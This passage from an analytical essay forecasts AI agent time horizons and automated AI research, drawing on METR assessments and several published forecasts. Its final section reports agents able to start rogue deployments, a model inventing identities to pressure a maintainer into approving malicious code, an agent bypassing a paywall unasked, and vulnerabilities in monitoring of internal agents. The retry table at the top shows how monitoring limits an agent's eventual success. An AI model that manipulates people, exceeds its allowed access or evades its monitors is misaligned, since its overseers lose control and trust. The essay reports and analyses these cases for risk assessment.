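| Chance that a failure gets the agent stopped (*d*) | *s* = 1% | *s* = 10% | *s* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 20% | 5% | 36% | 83% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

An agent's average success rate alone is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, because monitoring also matters. An agent that fails nine times in ten under weak monitoring is slightly more likely to succeed eventually (69%) than one that fails half the time under much stronger monitoring (67%).

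Failure matters less in AI research than in a covert operation, because the company running the agents wants them to try again. An agent can test a hundred small changes to a training program and keep the one that speeds it up most. It can't run a hundred tests that each use most of a company's computers for months, so choosing what to run still takes judgment. Failure matters more for an agent that supports itself than for one doing AI research, because it has to cover its costs every month.

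### Dates from the trend

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the time horizon for the best models of December 2026 from which to extrapolate. Forty hours is a cautious guess. If horizons had doubled every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, they would now be close to 70 hours.

The 50% horizon must double 2.06 times (log₂(167/40)) to grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours. That takes about seven months if it doubles every 3.6 months (tenfold growth in a year), or about 14 months at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. If the 80% horizon is 4 to 10 times shorter than the 50% horizon, it needs another 2 to 3.3 doublings to reach 167 hours, which adds 7 to 12 months at the faster rate and 14 to 23 at the slower one.

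| Milestone, starting from 40 hours in December 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon reaches 167 hours | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 80% horizon reaches 167 hours, if 4 times shorter | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| 80% horizon reaches 167 hours, if 10 times shorter | July 2028 | January 2030 |

If the true starting point is 80 hours, every date moves one doubling earlier. These dates are also for tidy software tasks. The rough estimate from OpenAI's delegated research was a 50% horizon of about two hours in October, doubling every five months, which would put the same milestone in spring 2029.

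None of the dates marks when a particular danger will arrive. The AI Futures Project looked for alternatives to time horizons when forecasting an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

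The faster growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes much of it to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which started from a small share of training compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, companies can't keep expanding it so quickly, and the essay predicts that doubling times will return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. A commenter on the essay saw signs of this in the 80% horizons, which rose steeply up to OpenAI's o3 and then returned to their earlier slope. Growth in computing may also slow later, since the essay predicts that further expansion after 2030 will cost trillions of dollars.

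Better scaffolds, models that keep learning while in use, or AI assistance with research could instead speed up growth. The essay guessed that AI would double the pace of research inside AI companies once time horizons reached about six months, in early 2028. METR has already estimated a similar acceleration at one company, though horizons are probably far below six months. Either research speeds up at much shorter horizons than the essay assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

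Long projects also may not require long horizons. Cotra observes that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide, while a year-long software project is usually a collection of shorter pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the others, handing out pieces and keeping records, so that no single agent would need to understand the whole project. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Errors in handovers between agents are another reason for doubt. But agents can keep writing things down long after people would lose patience, so the method might work for many software projects.

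How easily an agent can check its work matters too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It put the 90% horizon at only hours or days. A project that allows many attempts could rely on the 50% horizon, but one that has to work the first time would be limited to something closer to the 90% horizon.

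### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Forecasts of this kind have recently underestimated the pace of progress. In January, Cotra guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40, but Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 by February. The tests behind that figure included 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

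In March, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Tenfold growth in a year would take Opus 4.6's 12 hours to roughly 90 by the end of December, so her new guess in effect assumes that the fast trend continues. She also predicted that METR would have trouble making tasks that could test that guess. METR did stop trusting measurements above 16 hours on that task set, so those tasks can't show how far off either guess was.

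### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the automation of AI research. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing.

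The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's assessment, reports that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

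Readers can't check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how their scores relate to broader ability. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

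Doubling the overall pace would require much more than doubling researchers' speed, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
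2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. Labour then has to increase by the square of two to three, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After some months of it, the increase has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra notes that this agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The result depends heavily on the second step. If algorithmic progress is proportional to *L*ᵃ, where *L* is labour and *a* is its weight, a speed-up of 2.5 times requires 2.5^(1/*a*) times the labour. That is 6.3 times with equal weights (*a* = 0.5), 3.7 times if *a* is 0.7, and 21 times if *a* is 0.3. Nobody knows the right value of *a*, so the agreement with the staff's reports may be a coincidence.

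Direct measurements are still scarce. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, randomly assigned. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the study compared two AI models, it does not show how much either would help compared with working without AI. The task also had a clear score and required little judgment about what was worth researching.

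Output can also be misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Faster research does not necessarily mean more immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But it disagreed about how close those models were to a level that calls for more caution, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

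### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of the assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. (The rate of progress had risen by 90%, and 80% of that increase is about 70% of the former rate.) In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

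They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean, roughly, AI researchers good enough that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

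They estimated these dates in several ways. They got mid to late 2027 by extrapolating the quality of AI's research judgment, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated, and mid-2028 by extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7, and a later date if they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

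These methods are less independent than they look, since most rely on data from one company or on METR's interpretation of that data. If Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than METR thinks, or has another cause, several of the forecasts will change together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and call their explanation of the old model's failure highly preliminary.

The group has also been wrong in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Within a year of finding their scenario too fast, the same forecasters found AI's contribution to research five months ahead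 of it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a somewhat later date. In May 2026, he wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* that AI research with no human involvement was more than 60% likely by the end of 2028. He based this estimate on public information and said he was reluctant to believe it.

### Objections to a 2027 date

The acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores may have little to do with AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's collection of posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in mid to late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Each company's scores sped up once, by about the same factor, with Anthropic's following about a year after OpenAI's, so both could reflect the same gain from large-scale reinforcement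 learning.

This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the change in late 2025. It does less to explain why progress remained fast through October 2026, and METR's attribution to AI applies mainly to that continued progress. Mowshowitz (2026) also argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores from unreleased models make it hard to see the recent gains as a single jump. A one-off improvement in training should leave progress fast but steady, while research that increasingly automates itself should keep speeding up. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to distinguish these two patterns.

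Even full automation might not cause runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation now looks closer, but treats whether progress would then keep accelerating without more computers as a separate question. For that to happen, more capable AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research despite limited computing for experiments, and the research has to yield still better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. A doubling of progress without a compute bottleneck also rules out the most pessimistic views of the second link, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Some algorithms may also work only at scales that nobody can test without larger computers.

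Sceptics who stress the importance of judgment can point to the models' weak results in Epoch AI's workplace tests and in METR's test-design task. If choosing the right experiment is the scarce skill, faster coding will eventually leave researchers waiting for good ideas. Poor judgment would hold back AI research more than a cyber operation, in which the goal is clear and success is easy to recognise. People can also supply the judgment while agents do the rest, which appears to be how Anthropic is getting its present speed-up.

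### Rogue deployments and the incidents of 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from agents inside AI companies. For this pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. The main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Starting one takes much less ability than keeping it running against people trying to shut it down, which is the task that compounding errors make hard.

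In several disclosed incidents, agents took harmful or unauthorised actions even though they were not reliable on long tasks. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic confirmed another case, in which Claude, during routine work on an internal statistics project, got around a paywall without being asked to and collected vote counts from the state of Georgia. It took only totals, not individual voter records. The agent overstepped to finish its assignment, and there is no sign of a wider plan.

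Agents also played a part in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR briefly investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Cotra, who wrote about the attack when it happened, considers the acceleration at Anthropic much more important evidence about AI risk.

These cases show that an agent can cause trouble without being dependable. Pressuring a stranger or getting past a paywall takes a short chain of actions, which an agent can complete even if it fails at most of its longer projects. No agent in these cases supported itself for months or built its successor. The cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many similar runs ended harmlessly, and the list would not include an agent that went unnoticed.

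Monitoring therefore matters a great deal while agents remain unreliable, because it determines how many attempts they get. In the retry formula, an agent with a 10% success rate and unlimited attempts eventually succeeds 69% of the time if monitors catch one failure in twenty, but only 18% of the time if they catch half. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks probing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version in place up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its live system, but METR has not verified this.
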